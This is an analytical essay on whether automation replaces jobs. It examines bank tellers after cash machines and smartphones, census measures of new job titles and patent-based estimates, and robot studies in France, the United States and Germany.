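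The national figures look better than the urban ones. According to Autor, the United States had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, although the number of cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010. But American employment grew by more than 40% over those thirty years, so tellers' share of all jobs fell, as Autor points out. If the number of tellers had grown at the same rate, there would have been more than 700,000 of them in 2010.

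Banks as a whole shed staff in the years Bessen studied, even though tellers kept their jobs. FRED's *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2025), which covers banks, savings institutions and credit unions, shows their workforce falling from 1.97 million in 1988 to 1.80 million in 2004. Much of the decline came in the early 1990s, after a wave of failures among savings institutions, so cash machines are not the obvious cause.

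Maintaining the machines created very few jobs inside the banks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2007 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* lists 430 bank employees who repaired computers, cash machines and office machines, compared with 545,470 tellers. Outside contractors do much of this work, so the total was higher, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to be significant next to the number of tellers.

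### Online banking and the smartphone

The writer David Oks argued in March 2026 that smartphones reduced the number of bank teller jobs, though cash machines had not. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but smartphones gave customers less reason to visit them.

In the suburban example, suppose that two-thirds of the branch's customers would now stay with the bank even if the branch closed, because they bank by phone. Keeping it open then earns the bank only $300,000 a year. Even if shorter queues mean the branch needs only seven tellers, they cost $350,000, so the bank closes it. The cash machine had removed seven of the original 20 jobs, and the closure removes the rest. The bank also has no reason to open another branch in the next suburb, so changes in the number of branches, which had protected tellers' jobs, now add to the losses.

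According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, new bank branches used to drive growth in teller jobs, but the number of branches has been declining because of technological change. It gives the example of customers depositing cheques by photographing them with their phones.

That example helps explain the timing. People could check a balance or move money on a home computer in the late 1990s, when banks were still adding branches. But many Americans were paid by paper cheque, which most home computers couldn't accept. Once phones with cameras could accept cheques, one of the most common remaining reasons to queue at a bank disappeared.

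Oks's contrast between the cash machine and the phone is a little too sharp, however. A phone can't hand out cash, so banks could not have closed so many branches if customers had still needed a teller for every withdrawal. Cash machines had already reduced that need before customers began banking by phone.

Cash machines are still taking over tellers' work. Newer ones can issue debit cards, and some have a video link that lets one teller serve customers at several branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects these machines to reduce the number of tellers in each branch while online banking reduces the number of branches.

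It counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13%, or about 1.4% a year. This would be much slower than the recent decline. Banks and closely related firms lost nearly 6% of their tellers a year between 2019 and 2023. The loss then slowed to about 2% a year, judging by the 317,340 tellers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credit Intermediation and Related Activities* reports for the whole lending industry in 2025. At 2% a year, about 18% of teller jobs would be gone by 2035.

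### The financial crisis and bank mergers

The iPhone went on sale in 2007, a year before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Banks failed, merged and cut costs, so some tellers would have lost their jobs even without smartphones.

Comparing tellers with total staff gives one estimate of the crisis's part in the decline. From 2007 to 2016, total staff at banks, savings institutions and credit unions fell by 6.2%, while the number of tellers fell by 19.4%, or 105,780. If the number of tellers had also fallen by 6.2%, the loss would have been about 33,700 jobs. The other 72,000, roughly two-thirds of the total, reflect a shift away from tellers in particular.

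This calculation could understate the effect of the crisis. When two banks with branches on the same street merge, they close one of the branches, which eliminates more teller jobs than head-office jobs. But American banks also merged in large numbers during the 1990s, and the number of urban branches still grew. Merged banks closed so many branches without opening others only after branches had become less valuable.

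Total employment in the FRED series fell from 1.87 million in 2007 to 1.77 million in 2010 and 1.72 million in 2015, then partly recovered to 1.81 million in 2023. Teller jobs did not recover after the crisis and instead began to disappear faster.

| Period | Average change in the number of tellers per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | −2.4% |
| 2016–2019 | −3.7% |
| 2019–2023 | −5.9% |
| 2023–2025 | −2.0% |

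(The first row covers banks, savings institutions and credit unions. The next two add related firms, such as mortgage brokers and payment processors, and the last covers the whole lending industry.)

The crisis ended around 2010, so it can't explain why the decline was fastest a decade later. The pandemic can explain part of it, because many branches closed their lobbies in 2020 and customers who had avoided banking apps had to learn to use them. Employers in other industries were also competing hard for low-paid workers in 2021 and 2022, so some branches may have had too few tellers because they couldn't fill the jobs. For the years after 2016, Oks's argument holds up fairly well against the crisis as an explanation. For the years before, the evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of phones from those of mergers and cost-cutting, and few Americans had a smartphone when the decline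 began.

### Developers hired and tellers lost

Banks need people to build and run the apps that customers now use instead of branches. If technical jobs replaced tellers' jobs one for one, many of the new jobs should be at the banks themselves.

Official tables group banks, savings institutions and credit unions under "depository credit intermediation" (industry code NAICS 5221). The tables for 2007 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for 2016 cover this industry alone, but later tables combine it with related firms (NAICS 5223). To compare 2016 with later years, the table below adds the Bureau's figures for those related firms to its 2016 figures for NAICS 5221.

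| | Banks, 2007 | Banks, 2016 | Banks and related firms, 2016 | Banks and related firms, 2019 | Banks and related firms, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 545,470 | 439,690 | 466,100 | 416,870 | 326,620 |
| Software staff | 12,630 | 22,800 | 33,560 | 41,620 | 64,790 |
| All computer occupations | 48,170 | 74,470 | 102,300 | 121,520 | 144,660 |
| Total staff | 1,792,950 | 1,682,040 | 1,972,290 | 2,045,410 | 2,039,630 |

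"Software staff" are mainly programmers and developers. "All computer occupations" also includes workers such as systems analysts, network administrators and help-desk staff. The ratios below are the jobs gained in each category divided by the teller jobs lost.

| Period | Tellers lost | Software staff added per 100 tellers lost | Computer staff added per 100 tellers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | 105,780 | 10 | 25 |
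| 2016–2019 | 49,230 | 16 | 39 |
| 2019–2023 | 90,250 | 26 | 26 |

Within the industry, new software jobs came nowhere near replacing lost teller jobs one for one. Even in the best period for developers, banks and related firms added about one software job for every four teller jobs that disappeared.

The earlier rows are less reliable than the last because the job classification changed. The statisticians grouped web developers with network analysts in 2007 but with software staff in 2016, and by 2019 they had added software testers to the software group. Both changes make the growth in software jobs look larger than it was. The figure of 26 is the most trustworthy because the Bureau of Labor Statistics tables for 2019 and 2023 use the same definitions. However, these tables, like the official count of developers, are slow to show sudden changes.

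Software also took over work done by other bank employees. Between 2007 and 2016, banks lost 231,350 office and administrative jobs, more than twice as many as they lost in tellers alone. The number of clerks who open new accounts fell by more than half, from 79,520 to 37,550, and data-entry jobs fell by two-thirds. The number of computer operators, an occupation created by earlier automation, fell from 6,680 to 1,620. Banks added only about four software jobs for every 100 office and administrative jobs they lost.

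In 2023 the average teller in this industry earned $38,820 a year and the average member of the software staff earned $135,450. At those rates, the 90,250 teller jobs lost since 2019 would have cost $3.5 billion a year in wages, and the 23,170 software jobs added cost $3.1 billion. Banks therefore added 26% as many software jobs as they lost teller jobs, but the pay for the added jobs equaled about 90% of what they saved on tellers.

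### Software jobs outside the banks

Many of the people who write a bank's software are not on its payroll. Large banks often belong to a parent company whose head office counts as part of a separate industry, "management of companies". That industry even included 3,810 tellers in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many banks, especially small ones, rent their online banking systems from specialist suppliers, whose developers count as software or data-processing workers. Payments companies that have no branches and take no deposits usually fall into another category, and American employment statistics don't include programmers in India.

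One-for-one replacement between 2019 and 2023 would have required these other employers to add about 67,000 American software jobs because of the move away from branches. That is about 4% of the country's 1.7 million developer jobs, so it is conceivable. The bank tables therefore show that banks themselves did not replace their tellers with developers, but they can't show whether the economy as a whole did.

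The opposite error is to count all new software jobs as replacements for teller jobs, which overstates how many were replaced. Banks employ developers to detect fraud, run trading systems and comply with regulations, and they would have hired many of them even if every customer still came to the counter.

Online banking created some work that branches never needed. Banks and related firms employed 8,070 information security analysts in 2016 and 12,600 in 2023. The number of detectives and investigators they employed rose from 860 to 2,960, probably in part because fraud had moved online. Together these two occupations added about 6,600 jobs, or five for every 100 teller jobs lost over the same seven years.

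### Who works in banks instead

Total employment in banking has been steady since 1991, staying between 1.72 and 1.87 million every year in the FRED series. In 2024 it was 1.79 million, 4% lower than in 2007. Tellers made up 30% of bank staff in 2007. By 2023 they made up 16% of the staff of banks and related firms, and growth in other jobs had offset most of the loss of teller jobs.

| Occupation, in banks and related firms | 2016 | 2023 | Change |
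|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 466,100 | 326,620 | −139,480 |
| Supervisors of office staff | 133,250 | 91,690 | −41,560 |
| Customer service representatives | 165,720 | 134,890 | −30,830 |
| Financial sales agents | 137,390 | 240,170 | +102,780 |
| Software staff | 33,560 | 64,790 | +31,230 |
| Financial managers | 81,300 | 106,250 | +24,950 |
| Personal financial advisers | 32,320 | 48,360 | +16,040 |
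| Management analysts | 17,320 | 32,010 | +14,690 |
| Financial examiners | 12,980 | 24,460 | +11,480 |
| Loan officers | 162,720 | 167,130 | +4,410 |

Sales gained by far the most jobs. Banks and related firms added 74 financial sales agents for every 100 tellers they lost between 2016 and 2023. In banks alone, the figure for 2007 to 2016 was also 74. These agents sell investments and other financial products, and their work is close to the relationship banking that Autor described.

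Some of this growth may come from changed job titles. A bank might replace a teller who only counts cash with a "banker" who opens accounts, recommends credit cards and still cashes the occasional cheque. If the bank reports that person as a sales agent, the statistics show a teller's job lost and a sales job gained, even though someone still serves customers in the same branch. Pay data give some support to this explanation. From 2007 to 2016 the median wage of all bank staff rose by 30%, but the median for sales agents fell from $22.49 an hour to $22.01 as their number rose two and a half times. That would happen if banks were reclassifying more junior staff as sales agents, but also if they were hiring many inexperienced salespeople.

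Between 2019 and 2023, banks and related firms lost 151,030 office and administrative jobs and gained 145,250 jobs in all other occupations, or 96 for every 100 lost. This is the closest the case comes to one-for-one replacement, and far more of the gain came from salespeople, managers and advisers than from developers.

The new jobs may have had causes other than automation, so 0.96 is not a replacement ratio. House and share prices rose over the period, which gives banks more lending and investment business regardless of changes in teller work. New rules can also create jobs checking that banks follow them.

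Banks employed only 9% fewer people in 2024 than in 1987, but this small decline can understate how much work automation replaced. American employment has grown by more than half since 1987, and Americans have become much richer, so without cash machines, computers and phones, banks would probably have needed many more staff.

### What became of the tellers

Some tellers move up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says they can become head tellers, move into sales or become loan officers. Loan officers earned a median of $76,690 in 2025, compared with $43,030 for tellers.

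Moving from teller to loan officer can't have been common, because hardly any new loan officer jobs appeared. Banks added 2,160 between 2007 and 2016, about two for every 100 teller jobs lost. From 2016 to 2023, banks and related firms added three for every 100, and the number of loan officers was falling after 2019. Tellers could also replace loan officers who retired, but they would have competed with graduates. A loan officer typically needs a bachelor's degree, whereas most teller jobs require only a high school diploma and brief training.

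The growing sales jobs were a more realistic option for tellers. They were often in the same branches, and tellers who had been recommending the bank's products already had some of the experience. In 2023 the median sales agent in the industry earned $28.78 an hour, and the median teller earned $18.09. But the tables count positions without tracking workers between jobs, so they can't show how many of the new agents had been tellers.

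Most of the decline probably happened without dismissals. The official projection is that banks will lose about 4,500 teller jobs a year up to 2035 but still hire 26,800 tellers a year to replace people who retire or change occupation. This implies that about 31,000 people will leave the occupation each year, or roughly one teller in ten. If turnover was similar between 2019 and 2023, when the number of tellers fell by nearly 6% a year, banks could have made the whole reduction by not replacing everyone who left.

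New jobs can offset lost ones nationally without doing so in every town. When a bank closes the only branch in a small town, its tellers may have no other branch within reach, even if the same bank is hiring in a city two hours away. In rural areas such as south-west Oklahoma and southern Illinois, tellers' share of jobs is about three times the national figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

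For the tellers who stayed, the median wage in banks and related firms rose from $15.02 an hour in 2019 to $18.09 in 2023. That was about as fast as consumer prices rose, but slower than pay growth in the rest of the industry. Where banks cut staff by leaving posts empty, the loss fell mainly on school-leavers who would once have started as tellers and now have to look for a first job elsewhere.

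## How many people work in kinds of job that are new

Most of the jobs that offset the loss of bank tellers were in occupations that had existed for decades, such as sales and management. Optimists about automation also expect new kinds of work to appear. Estimates of how many Americans work in new kinds of job range from less than 1% to about 60%, depending on what researchers define as new, how far back they look and how they count workers.

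### New titles in the census lists

Ordinary job statistics don't show new kinds of work because they sort everyone into a few hundred broad occupations. Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, avoided this problem by comparing successive versions of the official lists used to classify jobs. Lin found more new work in places that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries.

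*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to the whole period since 1940. Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words. Census Bureau staff look up each description in an index of about 35,000 job titles, which assigns it to a broad occupation. When staff keep seeing a title that isn't in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the 1950 edition, "artificial intelligence specialist" the 2000 edition and "sommelier" the 2010 edition.

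Autor and his colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before, partly by software and partly by hand, and discarded titles that only reworded an existing one. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new, because the index already had "software developer".

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of people with each title, so the paper multiplies the number of people in each occupation by the share of its titles that were new. If an occupation has 200 titles, 10 of them new, and employs a million people, this method counts 50,000 of those people as doing new work.

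### Why 60% is not a replacement ratio

The 60% is a share of the jobs that exist now, so it doesn't measure how many disappeared. Three countries could each have 100 jobs today, 60 of them with new titles, and have lost different numbers of old jobs.

| | Jobs in 1940 | Old jobs lost | Jobs in new titles | Jobs today | New jobs per job lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | (nothing to replace) |
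| Country B | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Country C | 160 | 120 | 60 | 100 | 0.5 |

The United States looks most like country A. About 47 million Americans had jobs in 1940, and about 156 million did in 2018. If 40% of the 2018 jobs had titles that already existed in 1940, that is 62 million jobs, more than the total in 1940. Employment in old kinds of work therefore grew overall, although many individual trades shrank or vanished.

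The census index can't show how much work has been lost, because the Bureau doesn't systematically remove titles that have died out. A new title also doesn't always mean new work. People served wine in restaurants long before 2010, but too few of them called themselves sommeliers for the Bureau to list the title. Technology doesn't explain every new title either. "Conference planner" and "drama therapist" probably arose more from higher incomes and changing tastes than from any invention, though automation may have helped raise those incomes.

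### Counting people instead of titles

The estimate of 60% assumes that a new title has as many workers, on average, as an old title in the same occupation. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, using confidential answers to Census Bureau surveys from about 18 million workers between 2011 and 2023. They matched each person's own description of their job to the closest title in the index.

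One study found that 18.3% of workers held job titles added since 1970. An older method, which infers the share of workers from the share of titles that are new, gives 32.8% for the same titles. Its largest error was in sales, where 45% of titles were new but only 7% of workers held one. It underestimated the share in health services, where 43% of titles were new but 54% of workers held one.

The direct count is probably somewhat low, because Autor and colleagues counted doubtful matches as old work. But if the 60% is too high by the same proportion, the true share is about a third. The error may be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to attract workers. Even so, the direct count casts doubt on the claim that most Americans now work in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

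Estimates for single decades are even less reliable, and two series move in opposite directions between 1990 and 2000. Esposito and Zhang report that Lin's estimate of new work fell from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. Using the 2024 data of Autor and his colleagues, they calculate that the share rose from 3.8% to 11.4%. Lin took the new titles for those decades from a different official list, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The Census Bureau also added few titles to its own index for 1990, apparently for administrative reasons, so some titles that emerged in the 1980s may not have entered until 2000.

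The lowest figure is 0.5%, for industries created since 2000, which Susskind takes from the economists Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey. This measure leaves out new kinds of job in old industries, such as that of a cybersecurity analyst at a bank.

| What counts as new | New since | Measured in | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (Berger and Frey) | 2000 | 2010 | 0.5% |
| Job title (Lin) | About 1990 | 2000 | 4.4% |
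| Job title, estimated from the census index | 1990 | 2000 | 11.4% |
| Job title, counted from workers' own answers | 1970 | 2011–2023 | 18.3% |
| Job title, estimated from the census index | 1970 | 2011–2023 | 32.8% |
| Job title, estimated from the census index | 1940 | 2018 | About 60% |

### Which inventions lead to new titles

Autor and colleagues studied how much of the new work comes from technology by comparing occupations with the text of US patents issued from 1920 to 2018. They wanted to separate automation from augmentation, which makes what people produce better, more varied or more useful.

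Their software turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things had similar numbers even when they used different words. It then compared every patent with two descriptions of each occupation. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's titles in the census index, which describe what the occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks listed for that occupation in a government dictionary. The researchers kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

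A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails, for example, counted as augmentation for beauty workers, and a 1976 patent on an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers. A patent for a wash-and-wear coat, which saves a trip to the dry cleaner, counted as automation for laundry workers. The same patent can count as augmentation for one occupation and automation for another, or as both for the same occupation.

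Occupations with many augmentation patents also tend to have many automation patents, with a correlation of 0.63 from 1940 to 1980 and 0.74 afterwards. This may partly be because the software doesn't always separate the two kinds correctly. But an occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade, while automation patents made no reliable difference.

The reasoning here could be circular, because the researchers used job titles both to identify augmentation and to measure its effect. But the results were similar when they removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents.

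A more serious problem is that rising demand for an occupation could attract inventors and create job titles at the same time, without one causing the other. Economists address this with an "instrument", something that changes the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. The instrument here was breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. A breakthrough patent has text unlike that of previous patents but similar to that of later ones. Breakthroughs lead to more patents in the same field about twenty years later, and inventors are unlikely to have timed them to suit a distant boom in a particular occupation.

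With this instrument, augmentation still led to new job titles and automation did not. Doubling an occupation's augmentation patents raised its employment growth by about 2.5 percentage points over a decade, and doubling its automation patents lowered it by about 2.9 points. The results held both inside and outside manufacturing.

The instrument is imperfect because a breakthrough in electronics could affect jobs in ways that later patents don't capture. But it greatly weakens the argument that patents merely follow jobs.

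New work also comes from changes in demand that have little to do with inventions. When imports from China grew after 1990, American occupations exposed to them gained fewer new job titles, a shortfall those occupations had not shown in the previous two decades. Changes in the age of the population had the opposite effect and help explain new titles among nurses, housekeepers and waiters.

Government spending can also increase the share of people in new kinds of job. Autor and colleagues looked at counties where the US government had financed large factories during the Second World War. In 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of job was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, though there had been no difference in 1940. A replacement ratio for technology therefore shouldn't include all new work.

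### The balance since 1980

The estimates for the periods before and after 1980 suggest that augmentation became weaker and automation stronger.

| Effect over a decade of 10% more patents | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents, on the number of new titles | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Augmentation patents, on employment growth | +0.52 points | +0.28 points |
| Automation patents, on employment growth | −0.28 points | −0.51 points |

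These figures use the breakthrough instrument, and the early ones are imprecise. The automation effect before 1980 could be zero, and the changes between the two periods could be due to chance. Comparisons without the instrument are more precise and show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

MIT News, published by Autor's university, summarised the research more boldly, reporting that "on net", and particularly since 1980, technology had replaced more American jobs than it had generated. Autor made a narrower claim in the article, that there "does appear to be" faster automation and slower augmentation since 1980 than in the four decades before.

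The published paper doesn't contain a net count of jobs. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures "lack sufficient cardinality" for definitive conclusions, meaning that the number of matched patents can show which occupations technology affected more, but not reliably how much more. Ten patents don't necessarily represent twice as much automation as five, and an automation patent can't be assumed to have as large an effect as an augmentation patent.

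The method also measures only differences between occupations in the same industry, so it can't show whether the industry gained or lost jobs overall. Suppose an industry's machinists face many automation patents and its engineers face few. The gap in job growth is 10 points whether machinists' jobs grow by 5% and engineers' by 15%, or machinists' jobs shrink by 10% and engineers' stay the same. The industry gains jobs in the first case and loses them in the second. The method also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries, which accounted for most of the replacement in the insurance example.

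The direction of the change since 1980 is more credible than the claim of a net loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar shift after 1987 using a different kind of evidence, labour's share of income. Neither method measures how many jobs technology has created or destroyed.

### Who does new work and what it pays

Autor and colleagues matched individual workers to job titles, so they could also see who does new work. Education made the largest difference apart from self-employment, which made new work less likely. People with postgraduate degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high school graduates of similar background in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30, women and people in cities were also slightly more likely to do it.

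In the 1940s, factory and office jobs made up more than 40% of new work for people with less than four years of college. They now make up less than 25%, and health and personal services provide more.

On average, workers in titles added since 1970 earn roughly 16% more than other workers, but mostly because new titles are common in well-paid occupations. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earn only about 1.8% more. The difference is larger for recent titles and for those linked to technology. (The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which titles were linked to technology, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with it 95% of the time.)

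| When the title entered the index | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7% | +9.1% | +3.0% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | +0.2% | −1.3% |

Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people have the skills for it at first, and that the advantage fades as others learn them. The table fits that explanation, but it compares different jobs at one time rather than following the same jobs as they age. Job titles that were new in the 1970s may never have paid especially well. New jobs may also attract people who would have earned more anyway.

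In records that follow 1.8 million workers from 1940 to 1950, people who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar people who had not, even after accounting for whether their 1950 job was new. In 1950, 19% of them were in new work again, compared with 7% of those who had been in older kinds of job. New work may therefore keep going to the same people rather than to those whose jobs disappeared.

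### Two replacement ratios from the same data

The net reinstatement ratio that Esposito and Zhang propose compares new work with lost work directly:

net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from existing tasks,

with both measured from the same starting year. The unpaid hours of people starting businesses don't count.

Both authors are affiliated with micro1, a company that recruits experts to produce and check training data for AI developers, so the company has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for people. But their calculations use public data, and they state most of the limits themselves.

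Nobody has measured the displaced hours, so Esposito and Zhang used changes in employment across 306 American occupations between 1990 and 2018 for a historical comparison. They counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one. They estimated from the shares of new job titles that 32.4 million of the 160.7 million full-time equivalents in 2018 were in titles added since 1990.

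They divided this number by two measures of lost work. The first is the total number of jobs lost in occupations that shrank, 11.1 million, which gives a ratio of 2.92. The second adds up how far each occupation fell short of growing as fast as total employment, which comes to 29.6 million jobs and gives a ratio of 1.09.

Growth in total employment can differ from the number of jobs in new titles. In a small invented economy, for example, total employment grows by 25%, and 15 of the jobs at the end are in new titles.

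| | Jobs at the start | Jobs at the end | Jobs if it had grown by 25% | Absolute loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Drivers | 40 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Nurses | 20 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 125 | 10 | 25 |

The 15 jobs in new titles equal 1.5 times the absolute loss, or 0.6 times the shortfall. Someone could therefore use the same figures to report either that new work more than replaced the old or that it fell well short, depending on which measure they chose.

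Both measures of loss have faults. The absolute loss understates what automation removed because it leaves out the jobs an occupation would have added as the population grew. The shortfall includes those jobs, but it shows a loss in every slow-growing occupation, whether the cause was automation, imports or a change in taste. For example, it shows a loss of five jobs for the drivers, although there are more of them than before.

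Occupations that grow faster than average always gain exactly as much, relative to the average, as the others lose, even if automation plays no part. In the invented economy, nurses gain 25 jobs more than average growth would have given them, which equals the shortfall of clerks and drivers. So although the ratio of 1.09 is close to one-for-one replacement, it isn't evidence that anything keeps the two numbers in balance. Esposito and Zhang call it an "accounting analogue" and say it doesn't measure the hours that automation displaced.

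The estimate that 32.4 million people do new work is also probably too high, because it is based on shares of job titles. It puts 20.1% of employment in titles added since 1990, whereas the direct count found only 18.3% of workers in titles added since 1970, a period twenty years longer. The direct count lowered the earlier estimate from 32.8% to 18.3%, and reducing the 32.4 million in the same proportion gives a rough correction.

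| New work since 1990 | Divided by absolute losses | Divided by shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4 million (as published) | 2.92 | 1.09 |
| 18.0 million (with the rough correction) | 1.63 | 0.61 |

The four results range from well below one-for-one replacement to nearly three new jobs for each job lost. Changing what counts as a loss changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7, more than the correction does.

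Such a ratio can also look too low at first, because new work tends to enter the records later than losses do. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation of efficiency gains spread over seven years, paid hours dip by 0.23%, but an average delay of one to three years in recording new work would make that look like a fall of 0.6% to 1.0%.

### Jobs in new firms

New firms are another measure of job creation. By 1998, firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later provided 42.4% of American payroll jobs, or 45.7 million. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost about a million. Many new firms fail, but the survivors grow, and each year's group of new firms still had about 80% of its original jobs five years later.

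The jobs at new firms weren't necessarily new kinds of work, and computers may not have created them. A pizzeria that opened in 1985, for example, counts as a new firm.

Esposito and Zhang came closer to testing the effect of technology by comparing 84 industries according to how many automation patents applied to their workers. Relative to the average industry, those one standard deviation higher on this measure had lost jobs at older firms equal to about 5% of their 1978 employment by 1982. Newer firms had made up for less than one percentage point of this. By 1998 the relative loss at older firms was 9.4% and the relative gain at newer firms was 5.9%, which implies that new firms replaced about 63% of the lost jobs.

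That estimate is the closest this evidence comes to a replacement ratio linked to automation, but its margin of error runs from below zero to more than two new jobs for each one lost. It also covers only jobs within the same industry.

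## What robots and computers did to total employment

When robots remove jobs from a car plant, new jobs may appear at a cleaning company, a software firm or a restaurant. Studies of single firms tend to find that robots add jobs, while studies of regions have produced conflicting results. Studies that trace effects across industries tend to find that technology as a whole has added jobs. Much of the disagreement comes from what each kind of study leaves out.

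### Why firms that automate often grow

An industrial robot is a machine that people can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of manufacturing workers. Hours worked at the robot buyers grew about 11% more than at similar firms, which seems to show that robots create jobs.

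A firm that automates can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people to make 1,000 gearboxes a year. The first installs robots, which cut the staff it needs per 1,000 gearboxes to 80, and lowers its price. Half of the second factory's customers switch. The first factory now makes 1,500 gearboxes with 120 people, and the second makes 500 with 50. Employment has risen by 20% at the factory with robots, but the two factories together have lost 30 jobs. Comparing the two factories is even more misleading than looking at the first alone, because the second factory's job losses widen the gap between them.

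Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether firms lose jobs when their competitors buy robots by measuring how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. Where robot buyers made up 10 percentage points more of a firm's competition, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. In the average industry, growth at the robot buyers added 0.7% to hours worked, while losses at their competitors subtracted 3.9%. The industry gained only about 18 hours of work for every 100 it lost.

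That ratio is probably too low for the economy as a whole, because it leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years. But firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy robots, in which case the robots caused less of the buyers' growth. Other researchers found the same pattern among competitors in Spain as in France.

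### Robots in American regions

A regional study includes many of the people a single-firm study misses, such as workers at nearby competitors and in the shops where factory workers spend their wages. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 American commuting zones, or local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007.

They had figures for robots in each industry but not in each zone, so they estimated a zone's exposure from its mix of industries. In simplified form,

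exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per worker in that industry).

If the car industry adds 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a town where a fifth of workers make cars has an exposure of 20 robots per 1,000 workers. A town without a car plant has an exposure of zero.

American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as poor labour relations in a declining industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured how fast robots spread through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in robot adoption.

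One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's population in private-sector jobs by 0.39 percentage points compared with other zones, which is about six jobs per robot. It also lowered wages by 0.77%. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Marx described this kind of loss in his carpet factory example.

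The most exposed zones did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. The result held when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Detroit, the most exposed zone, and when they accounted for imports from China. Over the longer period to 2014, the loss was smaller, about four jobs per robot, possibly because lower wages had led employers to hire again.

Computers did not have the same effect as robots. Zones whose industries invested heavily in information technology did no worse than others and may have done slightly better. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the difference with their task model, in which robots take over workers' tasks while many other kinds of equipment make workers more productive.

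### Robots in German regions

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used the same approach to study 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records let them follow individual workers. They found that factories lost jobs, but the rest of the local economy gained slightly more than the factories lost.

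| Jobs per additional robot, compared with less exposed regions | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | About −2 | −1.7 |
| Rest of the local economy | About −4 | +2.0 |
| Total | About −6 | +0.3 |

(The American split is a rough calculation from Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures.)

The German figures imply a local replacement ratio of about 1.2, but they are imprecise. Under the narrower of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report, the total effect could range from a loss of nearly two jobs per robot to a gain of about two and a half. That range includes a loss of 1.7, which would mean that none of the lost factory jobs were replaced. Full replacement is the best estimate for Germany, but the data can't establish it firmly. They do make a local loss as large as the American one unlikely.

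Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, which firms buy from other firms. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained hardly any. Some jobs, like most of those in the insurance example, depend on customers spending the money they save when prices fall. Those jobs would be hard to detect by comparing German districts, because the people who save money on a cheaper car live all over the country and abroad.

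Some of the new service jobs may also be old factory jobs under another employer. If a car maker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the statistics show one fewer factory job and one more service job, even though the same person may be doing the same work. Dauth and colleagues note that German firms have increasingly outsourced such tasks and think automation may have sped this up. They don't estimate how many of the new jobs arose this way.

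### Why the two countries differ

Dauth and colleagues describe German factory job losses as about half the size of American ones, a larger gap than the table shows. Either way, most of the difference between the two countries comes from jobs outside factories.

Fewer layoffs are one likely reason robots hurt total employment less in Germany than in the United States. German firms that installed robots mostly kept their existing staff, moved them to new tasks in the same plant and hired fewer young people. Dismissing workers is expensive in Germany, and factory job losses were concentrated in districts with weaker unions. Without mass layoffs, local shops and builders probably kept more of their customers than those in American factory towns did.

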